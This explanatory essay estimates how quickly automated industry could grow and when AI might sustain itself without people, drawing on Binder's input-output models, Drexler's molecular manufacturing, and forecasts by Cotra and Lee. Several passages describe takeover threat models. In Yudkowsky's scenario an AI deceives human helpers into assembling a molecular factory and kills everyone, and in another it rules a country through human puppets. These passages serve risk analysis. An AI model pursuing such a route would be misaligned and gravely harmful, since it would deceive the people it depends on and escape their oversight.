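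New machinery also takes time to build. If it starts work T years after the economy sets aside the output for it, the economy that paid for it was smaller than the one it joins, by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate becomes

g = ((1 − a)/k) × e^(−gT) − d

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve this is to try values until the two sides match. The same toy economy gives these results:

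| Construction lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 1 year | 0.44 | 19 months |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 25 months |

Lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Halving k raises the growth rate from 0.73 to 1.57 without a lag, but only from 0.44 to 0.72 with a one-year lag.

### Binder's calculations

In a 2026 series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated the von Neumann growth rate of a real economy. He used US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables divide the economy into about 400 sectors. He added data on how much equipment and how many buildings each sector has, and how fast they wear out.

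With many sectors, the letters in the toy formula become tables of numbers. Let x be a list of each sector's output. A is a table of the inputs used up per unit of output, B of the capital required and D of the replacements for wear. If the economy reinvests everything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Each sector's output goes into inputs, replacements and new capital. Growth is fastest when the sectors are in one particular mix and all expand at the same rate. With a single sector, the equation reduces to the toy formula.

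Binder keeps 2017 production methods and changes only who does the work. He starts by treating labour as free, then adds the cost of robots and computers. A robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works nearly all the time produces about $260,000 of value a year, so at a cost of $30,000 it pays for itself in about six weeks. He then doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, to allow for poorer deposits and a change of energy source. Finally he adds average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The table gives the doubling time after each step:

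| Running total of what Binder includes | Wartime-style round-the-clock operation, with normal downtime | Every plant running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction lags | 14 months (1.2 years) | 9 months |

He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two columns. These figures assume that nobody consumes any of the output. If people consumed about half of it, doubling would take roughly twice as long. An AI economy without people would not have this delay.

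Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two or three times as much capital after several doublings, but this barely slows growth because metal mining is such a small part of the economy. Growth would slow more if Binder has underestimated the cost of robots and computing. If they cost ten times his central estimate, the doubling time for round-the-clock operation rises from about 11 months to 18, before lags. His figure for the computing needed to match a human brain comes from an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

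Energy is the largest physical uncertainty. Building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the world's oil. Binder also modelled two alternatives at costs projected for 2030, one economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage and another on nuclear power. Before lags, the solar economy doubles in about 18 months and the nuclear one in about 17, compared with 11 for fossil fuels. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, Binder agreed. The 1.2-year figure therefore looks too fast for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Coal is plentiful, and although people would avoid burning it because of the climate, an AI that did not care about people might burn it.

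Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. The doubling times ranged from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data gave distorted results. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of American accounts. But all these countries produce things in broadly similar ways, so the comparison cannot show whether those methods would work without people.

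Input-output analysis has had some success at prediction. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel America would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. Binder's projection departs much further from the economy in the tables, with machinery rising from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for growth of more than 30 per cent a year, warns against high confidence because predicting such growth extends economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

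### Getting from today's economy to that one

The doubling times above apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few foundries and machine-tool makers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder reports a separate calculation for the transition. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

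Electricity production takes longest to double because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Even with full reinvestment, energy production could not double in the first two years. Machinery and metal production could double within months, since they start small and the rest of the economy could shift resources to them. Binder's calculation keeps consumption at its present level, so people do not have to become poorer to pay for the new factories.

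Investing much less at the start would not delay growth in proportion, because the automated industry reinvests its own output. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national income into automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent.

Binder also considered how the robot economy could change its production methods. It could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. It could bring average factories closer to the standard of the best ones, and use more workers with less machinery, since robot labour would be cheap. Some old methods would become attractive again, because American industry in 1947 used much less capital per unit of output. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

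Another change would be to build cheaper machinery that wears out sooner. If new machines in the toy economy cost a sixth less but wear out twice as fast, k falls to 0.5 and d rises to 0.2, yet growth still increases from 0.73 to 0.8. Binder's figures for how far real equipment could go in this direction are engineering estimates he got from the AI model Claude, not measurements. He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, which by itself shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to between 9 and 10. Reaching the four-month end of his range would require much more to go right.

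In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also considers how fast energy production alone could grow with more advanced technology. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy powered by such panels can grow. Today's large solar farms take about a year. Binder sketches a system of thin panels that would last only one year, with the necessary storage and power lines, and concludes that it could double in ten days to a month. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer, but finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

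### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a different route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world. They expect industry to develop in three stages, though they call the piece a rough research note.

1. AI systems direct human workers, who still do the physical work.
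2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines build things from atoms and molecules, which is the idea behind molecular manufacturing.

They estimate that the first stage could multiply physical output by about ten. Better direction might make each worker twice as productive and each firm three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to ten. This stage would make people more useful to the AI, because the whole gain in output would depend on their labor.

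For the second stage, they estimate that robots would at first double in about a year. One of their methods compares American manufacturing's output with the capital it uses. The ratio is 2.6 to 5.4, so replacing the capital with its own output would take about two years. Factories that never closed and were managed by very capable AI would be faster, which lowers the estimate to roughly one year or less.

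Their other method starts from the cost of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, and building them quickly costs even more. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, they again arrive at about a year. They give this method less weight.

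This agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and both groups reason from American data on capital and output. Davidson and Hadshar add an estimate of how growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would last six months each and the three after that three months each. The nine doublings would take just over five years, instead of nine years at a constant growth rate, and leave 512 times as many robots.

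They estimate that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks at the shortest, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One reason to expect doubling times to fall is that small machines can often work faster in proportion to their size. One engineer roughly estimated that a workshop that copies itself could double in about five weeks, largely because his design made everything in it five times smaller. But animals do not have to make computer chips, and nobody has built such a workshop at any size.

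### Could AI do all the physical work?

Binder's growth rates apply only if machines can do every job in the industries that make machines. He argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, would bring this about. To do every job that a person can do remotely, an AI would have to control things in real time and reason about space and physical objects, and with those skills it could also operate a robot.

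Binder's evidence is that people have long done skilled work through machines. They have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook artificial hands that have no sense of touch. If people can do so much with such simple equipment, Binder reasons, then the main thing robots lack is a competent mind.

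The use of remote control is good evidence that much physical work does not need a human hand, but weaker evidence that none does. People chose it for jobs where it worked and where sending a person was dangerous or impossible, and other people stood by to maintain the equipment. Lee's doubts about touch, battery life and repair concern the remaining work. Binder answers that the AI could redesign production so that it no longer needed dexterous hands. That seems plausible for most of a factory, but it would mean redesigning thousands of different processes.

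A robot economy might also have no reason to grow if nobody bought its products. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another reader replied by imagining automated factories on an alien planet that could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted anything they made. The reply is right about what is physically possible. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

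### What a sector can hide

Binder's equation also assumes closure. Every input comes from one of the sectors in the table, and robots replace the workers in each sector at a known cost. He treats the economy as closed to trade, so anything American firms import, including ASML's lithography machines, counts as something American industry could make by its own methods. The equation estimates how fast an economy would grow if closure were complete, but it does not test whether complete closure is achievable.

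Even a table with 400 rows is too coarse to reveal a single missing skill, and it measures what an input costs, not how hard it is to replace. Suppose a sector with an output of $100 billion a year includes one chemical that sells for $10 million a year. Every chip factory needs the chemical, and only 300 people know how to make it. The chemical is 0.01 per cent of the sector's output, so even a hundredfold rise in its price would hardly affect the growth rate. But if those 300 people disappeared and no machine could do their work, chip factories could not make new chips.

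Readers of Binder's series raised this problem with chips in particular. One thought the difficulty of expanding production of the most advanced chips could well limit the whole economy. Binder doubted it, because chips account for only a small share of the capital required and the economy could build more chip factories to make up for long delays. But he conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. Another reader suggested that the most advanced lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older chips might be much easier to expand. An AI that could run on older chips would need more of them and more electricity, but would have fewer rare skills to replace.

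### One task in twenty

Binder argues that even if some tasks can't be automated, this would limit growth less than people suppose, because workers who lost their other tasks could move to the ones that remained. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and making anything takes 20 equally demanding tasks, with five workers on each. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks, and all 100 workers move to the last one. They can do 20 times as much of it as before, so output can rise to 20 times its earlier level. This assumes that the other 95 workers can learn the task. If it depends on tacit knowledge that takes ten years to acquire, the five who already have it will limit output in the meantime.

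This is a largely convincing answer to doubts about growth, which can continue while people still do one task. It does not show that the economy could run without people, because machines would then have to do every necessary task. Although the economy would be 20 times larger, it would still depend completely on people. If the 100 workers vanished, the last task would go undone and output would fall to zero, just as it would have before the machines arrived. The workers might even find it easier to stop the economy, because they would all be doing the same job.

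Binder expects that people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. That would take a little over four doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each, after the slower transition. The incentive would be strong, because a task that held back an economy that large would be extremely expensive. But this is a forecast about research, and the input-output tables contain no information about how hard the last task would be to automate. The incentive would also be weak for a task that a few people could do cheaply and in sufficient quantity, because it would not hold back growth.

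An AI would not have to automate every task that people do now, because it could choose methods that make some of those tasks unnecessary. The mathematician Edward Moore, who wrote about self-reproducing factories in 1956, recommended keeping the list of materials as short and the processes as simple as possible. A robot economy that used fewer materials, older chips and cruder machines would grow more slowly than Binder's, but it would have fewer tasks to automate and might become independent of people sooner.

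## Could an AI make what it needs directly from raw matter?

An automated industry would still need mines, smelters and chip factories. Molecular manufacturing would replace most of these with machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. Davidson and Hadshar expect this technology to come only after robots have taken over factory work. Some AI safety writers think a very capable AI could develop it before then, and so would need human help only briefly.

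### What raw matter leaves out

Air, water and ordinary rock contain nearly every element a machine needs. But an AI with the right elements would still need energy, a design, time to test it and somewhere to shed heat.

To get a tonne of carbon from the air, for example, a machine would have to strip five million cubic metres, because each holds only about 0.2 grams of carbon, in carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon releases about 33 gigajoules, and splitting the carbon dioxide again takes at least as much energy, whatever the machine's design. That is about 9 megawatt-hours, most of the electricity an American home uses in a year. The machine would also give off waste heat, and a small one working fast would soon overheat without cooling.

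The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed desktop machine for building diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place. Its main input would be a simple fuel such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, and it would also need electricity and cooling. An AI with only this machine would still depend on industry to drill for the gas, purify it and generate the power.

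The design is a separate problem, because physics may allow a machine that nobody knows how to build. A finished stone arch stands on its own, but a half-built one falls down, so a mason needs scaffolding as well as a drawing. In arguments about molecular manufacturing, one side often treats evidence that a machine could exist as if it showed how to build one, while the other often treats the lack of a known way to build it as proof that it could not exist.

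### Drexler's molecular factory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that states with such machines might discard their people. He worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT.

Chemists normally mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine controls where the molecules meet. A tool bonds to a fragment of a molecule, and an arm presses the fragment against a chosen spot on the product, where it forms a second bond. The arm then pulls the tool away, which breaks the first bond and leaves the fragment behind. According to a review by Open Philanthropy, a funder of research, *Nanosystems* proposes positioning molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a bond between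 two carbon atoms. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second.

Freitas and Merkle describe one of the book's robot arms as 100 nanometres long, about a thousandth of the width of a hair, with some 4 million atoms in 49 parts. Drexler calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. He also sketched a minimal assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which Freitas and Merkle say could tolerate one error in 100 million.

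If each operation added one atom, a device working at a million operations a second could place the minimal assembler's 20 million atoms in 20 seconds. At one error per 100 million operations, it would make an average of 0.2 errors per copy, and about 82 per cent of copies would have none. At one error per 10,000 operations, each copy would contain about 2,000 errors. The design therefore depends on extreme reliability as well as speed. Nobody has built the device, so the figures for both come from calculations.

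Drexler expects small machines to be fast because their parts travel shorter distances. If an arm one metre long takes a second to swing, an arm a millionth as long takes a millionth of a second when its tip moves at the same speed. A factory full of such arms could process its own weight in material a million times as fast.

Drexler's later design is a factory with computers, conveyor belts and arms of many sizes. The smallest arms make molecular parts, and larger ones join these into bigger parts until the product, which could be another factory, is large enough to see. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. Popular accounts often describe a swarm of tiny robots that can make anything.

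### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he did not think its assemblers were physically possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in Chemical & Engineering News, contains four letters between them.

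The exchange began with Smalley's argument, in a 2001 Scientific American article, that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's remark that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would position whole molecules, as ribosomes do when they make proteins in living cells.

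Smalley answered that a larger building block has more atoms to keep in order, so it would need even more fingers. Drexler replied that the atoms in a molecule are held by their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing else needs to hold them. Drexler had the stronger argument here, because ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) could do it too.

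But Smalley thought this concession undermined Drexler's case. He argued that enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone but not silicon crystals, steel or titanium, and a machine that could not make these materials could not make a radio or a computer memory. He also asked how the machine would obtain its enzymes and detect damaged ones.

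Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and arms, rather than water, would bring the molecules together. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction could reproduce the useful effects of a solvent or catalyst, and the factory would handle errors and breakdowns as other factories do, with computers and spare capacity. Smalley's rule about water was too strict, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents containing almost no water. Still, no known organism makes a silicon crystal, let alone a chip.

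Smalley's last objection was that reactions are hard to control. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, much as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. All the atoms involved have to move along one particular path, and guiding them takes a fairly large group of other atoms arranged around the reaction, as in an enzyme. Drexler had argued that keeping molecules apart until they are correctly placed would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one combination gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the molecules, the angle or the intended product. Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

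The exchange ended without settling its most important question, which was whether a factory that copies itself could carry out every reaction needed to make its own parts. It does not need every reaction in chemistry, but if it requires 20 kinds and only 19 work, it lacks closure, like a lunar factory that cannot make its own chips. Drexler had not produced a tested list of the required reactions, and Smalley had not shown that such a list was impossible.

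### The National Research Council's verdict

In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules come together by themselves because they fit, as water molecules do when they form ice. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices of moderate complexity.

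Complex products are harder to make, because simple self-assembly does not correct errors. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining wrongly, a product with 100 parts comes out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 parts does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories both deal with this by checking and sorting parts along the way.

The committee then went beyond its question to consider machines of Drexler's kind. It found that the technical arguments used accepted science, but that hardly anyone had demonstrated the key ideas in a laboratory. Calculating that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it", the committee wrote. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could eventually carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding researchers who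 could link their models to experiments.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of a "space elevator", a cable reaching from the ground into orbit. The comparison fits well because both proposals rested on sound physics but had very different results. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has a material that could make a practical elevator cable. A reader could not have predicted from the soundness of the physics which proposal would work.

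### What laboratories have built

Researchers have been able to move single atoms since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. They used a scanning probe, a very sharp needle that can sense and push atoms on a surface. Many early structures held together only at very low temperatures. To make more durable ones, researchers cover silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and use the needle to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, so that other atoms attach only in the gaps. The National Research Council reported that an Australian group had used this method by 2004 to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in silicon. In 2025, physicists described an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms placed this way.

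This is real manufacturing at the atomic scale, but it is very slow, and machines that people built and maintain do all of it. A needle placing one atom a second without pausing would take about 230 days to place the 20 million atoms in Drexler's minimal assembler. It would also have to build in three dimensions with many kinds of bond, while these experiments make only a few kinds of change to a nearly flat surface.

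The most direct attempt at Drexler's own programme was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. It hoped to have programmable assembly working in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on internet forums, found that all the publications the group listed were theoretical and that only one experimental team had joined.

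One of the theoretical papers examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool holds the pair through two germanium atoms, which should let go more easily than carbon would. In the simulation, lowering the pair onto the surface was easy because it released energy. But when the tool pulled away, leaving the pair behind took more energy than ripping it up again, and the tool failed to leave it in four attempts out of five. At that rate, the chance of ten successful placements in a row would be about one in ten million. The paper also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched. Smalley was wrong about fingers, but stickiness was a real problem for this tool.

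A later paper from the same programme reported that, in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, but admitted not having the expertise to judge it. An experiment could have settled this, but the experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group has ever imaged the atoms on the diamond surface, and without an image nobody can tell whether a placement has worked. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and used a needle to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found hardly any published work on the diamond method after 2013, although a commenter knew of at least two private companies still pursuing it.

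Protein design has moved much faster. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2025 Baker's group reported designing enzymes from scratch for a reaction with several steps, which earlier designers had found very difficult. They still had to make and test many candidates to find the ones that worked.

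Biologists can also rewrite a cell's entire genome. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. The function of about a third of those genes was unknown. In 2025 a team in Cambridge, England, described a bacterium whose genetic code it had compressed with more than 100,000 changes to its DNA. Both teams needed an existing living cell to read and copy the new DNA. As of 2025, no laboratory had used only non-living parts to make a cell that could keep reproducing.

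### What living cells prove

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves from common elements without human help. Some microbes need little more than air, sunlight, water and a few dissolved minerals. A bacterium has complete closure, meaning that it can make every part of another bacterium from simple chemicals. Anyone who argues that such machines are impossible therefore has to explain why the argument does not also rule out bacteria.

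Bacteria also reproduce quickly. A fast-growing cell weighs about 10⁻¹² grams and can divide every 20 minutes. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as heavy, and 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸, so with unlimited food, one cell's descendants would weigh a tonne after about 60 doublings, or 20 hours.

The bacteria would run short of several things long before that. A tonne of bacteria contains about 300 kilograms of dry matter, which takes roughly 600 kilograms of sugar and 300 kilograms of oxygen to make. In the last 20 minutes before reaching a tonne, they would have to absorb 150 kilograms of that oxygen, but a cubic metre of water in contact with air holds only about 8 grams.

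Suppose a tank can deliver 5 kilograms of oxygen an hour, which is good performance for a cubic metre of broth. The cells double freely for about 17 and a half hours, until they weigh some 8 kilograms. After that, the oxygen supply limits growth to about 17 kilograms of cells an hour, however many the tank already contains. At that rate the rest of the tonne would take another 60 hours, and the cells would run out of room before then.

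Heat would be as serious a problem as oxygen. Cells release about 14 kilojoules for each gram of oxygen they use, so the last doubling would give off about 2.1 gigajoules in 20 minutes, enough to boil away all the water in the tonne of cells. A brewery or a drug factory overcomes these limits with pumps, cooling pipes and a sugar supply, all of which come from ordinary industry.

Microbes that live on sunlight need space instead of sugar. A tonne of them stores about 6 gigajoules of chemical energy. A pond that turned 3 per cent of strong sunlight into cells would have to cover about a hectare to store that much in a day. Once the cells shade the whole pond, its area limits how fast they grow, so they no longer double at a steady rate.

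An AI would also need more than bacteria, which are mostly water, protein and fat, and contain no chips. Biologists have built simple logic circuits out of genes, but these typically take minutes or longer to switch, while a transistor switches billions of times a second. Forethought suggests that biological replicators might at some point stop copying themselves and start making increasingly complex machines, perhaps on instructions from an AI, but notes that bacteria may be too simple for this. Living things copy themselves from raw matter, but nobody has shown how to get from that to the hardware an AI runs on.

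### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to make what it needs directly from raw matter without much trouble. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that an AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world, such as the internet, could gain overpowering abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is molecular manufacturing.

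In the example, the AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a simple molecular factory. It orders the proteins from commercial suppliers and pays or persuades someone to combine them without knowing what they are for. The factory builds better machinery, which builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These artificial microbes are made of a diamond-like material and reproduce using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. The AI depends on people only at the beginning, and those people cannot use its dependence to restrain it because they do not know what they are helping with.

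Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound, meaning a smarter system would find something at least as good. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2. This is a fair point against people who thought the problem would remain out of reach. But predicting the shape of one protein is a much smaller task than designing a working factory out of many, especially one that makes machines from a different material.

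titotal's reply concentrates on that last step. Drexler also expected protein machines to come first, and they might provide better tools. But a protein arm would not stop two sticky diamond tools from fusing, and it would wobble more than the computer-controlled needles that laboratories already use. A self-sufficient version would also need some way to collect carbon, obtain energy and move about. titotal guesses that molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if it is possible at all, and that people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that tried to develop it.

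Commenters objected that this estimate was about human research, while Yudkowsky was writing about a mind far beyond ours. The objection has some force because titotal deliberately considered only the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects. The laboratory record shows that the problem is hard for people, but it can't show how hard it would be for a superintelligence.

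### Calculation or experiment?

The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the work an AI could do by calculation before any laboratory experiments. If it could do nearly all of it, the plan might take weeks and look like a few ordinary purchases. If it had to run thousands of experiments, it would need laboratories, staff or robots, and probably years.

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and molecules, but solving them exactly takes far too much computing for anything large. They use approximations instead, and the computing time for the most common kind rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If a material with 100 electrons takes a minute, one with 1,000 takes about 17 hours and one with 10,000 takes almost two years. An AI could use faster methods, and AI models can already speed up some of these calculations. But a faster answer can still be wrong. The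 two simulations of the germanium tool disagreed, with one predicting success a fifth of the time and the other every time, and nobody could do the experiment to find out which was right.

AlphaFold predicted protein structures accurately without solving those equations, so an AI may not need exact physics. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. No such collection exists for diamond-building machines, because nobody has built such a machine.

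Yudkowsky expects a much smarter system to need less evidence than people do. He notes that one bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by likelihood. If one of a million equally likely designs worked, an AI could find it with 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But building one design and seeing it fail rules out only that design, so testing designs one at a time would take half a million trials on average. To get close to 20, an AI would have to devise experiments that each tested about half of the remaining designs at once. Good scientists do this when they can, but they may learn nothing about the design from an experiment that fails because of a dirty sample.

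Being able to retry would make an AI much more likely to complete a plan with several steps. If there are five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working on any attempt, the chance that all five work first time is about 17 per cent. With up to three independent attempts at each step, it rises to 87 per cent. But every extra order and failed batch would give people another chance to notice.

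*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less in those that need slow or expensive experiments. If thinking became almost instant, a ten-year project that is 90 per cent thinking would take one year, while one that is half experiments would still take five. titotal thinks experiments make up a large share of the work in molecular manufacturing, since somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. An automated laboratory could do much of this in parallel, but the AI would first have to get one built by ordinary means.

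The evidence so far favours titotal on the need for experiments. Protein designers still test many candidates, even though they have far more data than anyone has about molecular factories. But nobody knows how many trials a superintelligence would need. The protein stage of Yudkowsky's plan looks much less far-fetched now than when he first described it, but the step from proteins to diamond looks about as hard as ever.

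### Would ordinary robots be enough?

One of titotal's commenters asked why larger self-copying machines would not come first if microscopic ones were possible. Forethought expects the larger ones to come first, and robot factories would need no new chemistry.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that molecular machines are only one way for an AI to get machinery that works without people. In its alternative scenario, an AI gains control of one country through human puppets and uses the country's industry to build robots that build more robots. The author sees chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses that the whole effort might take about a year. That looks very optimistic, since even Binder's round-the-clock economy takes 14 months to double once it has the right mix of industries.

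Other commenters debated how much the failure of the molecular route should weaken the wider warning. One imagined a woman who keeps saying a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She might still be right, but her listeners should trust her a little less. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. The first commenter is right that losing the leading example should count for something, but it should not count for much here because the case for robot factories never depended on molecular machines.

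The two routes would give people very different amounts of warning. Molecular machines could in theory grow from a beaker that nobody was watching. An AI that had to use ordinary robots would need mines, power stations and chip factories, which are hard to hide. It would also need people to run them until the robots could.

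## When could AI do without people, and what would show it coming?

A robot economy would take years to build, and people could watch it happening. Forecasters disagree widely about how many years. Cotra's and Lee's middle estimates for when AI could keep itself going with nobody left alive are about forty years apart.

### The forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone early in 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries. Later that month she put the chance of self-sufficiency by the end of 2026 at 2.5 per cent. For that to happen, AI would have to improve very rapidly, then work out how to run its whole supply chain with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots made each year, or with other machines it could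 repurpose.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best experts at any job they can do from a computer. Such AIs could use human labour to build robots, which might be running the mines and chip factories within a year or two. She expects little delay because AI companies are keen on new technology, face few rules and are already automating their own work. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over the supplier's work itself.

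In Cotra and Lee's June 2026 debate, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. He bases this on years of writing about robots. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's cars could handle about 99 per cent of situations, but it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99 per cent. Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the useful qualities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap ones. Subtracting that from his median puts the first such robot roughly 30 to 40 years away.

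Other forecasts fall closer to Cotra's. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers chips, power and everything needed to produce them. An industry at parity can run without people, at least slowly, so mid-2032 is a bolder date than "more likely than not within ten years", although in June Cotra still described ten years as her 50 per cent forecast. Greenblatt's own median for production is late 2034, but he also requires parity in fighting wars.

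Greenblatt warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate how long a step will take. His medians for research parity and for AI that outdoes top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects the next step to take only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each step has a small chance of a very long delay, and these chances add up, pushing the later median back.

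In August, Cotra checked some of her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that AI was progressing on her test tasks 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected, though party planning was only roughly on schedule. She did not automatically raise her odds on the extreme milestones, and she noted that easily specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI. The tests covered games, films, mathematics and party planning, so they are weak evidence about robots.

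### What the disagreement turns on

Factories alone are unlikely to account for a fifty-year wait. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) considered what would happen if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027, assuming that people would run the expansion without robots building more robots. They thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million a year was plausible.

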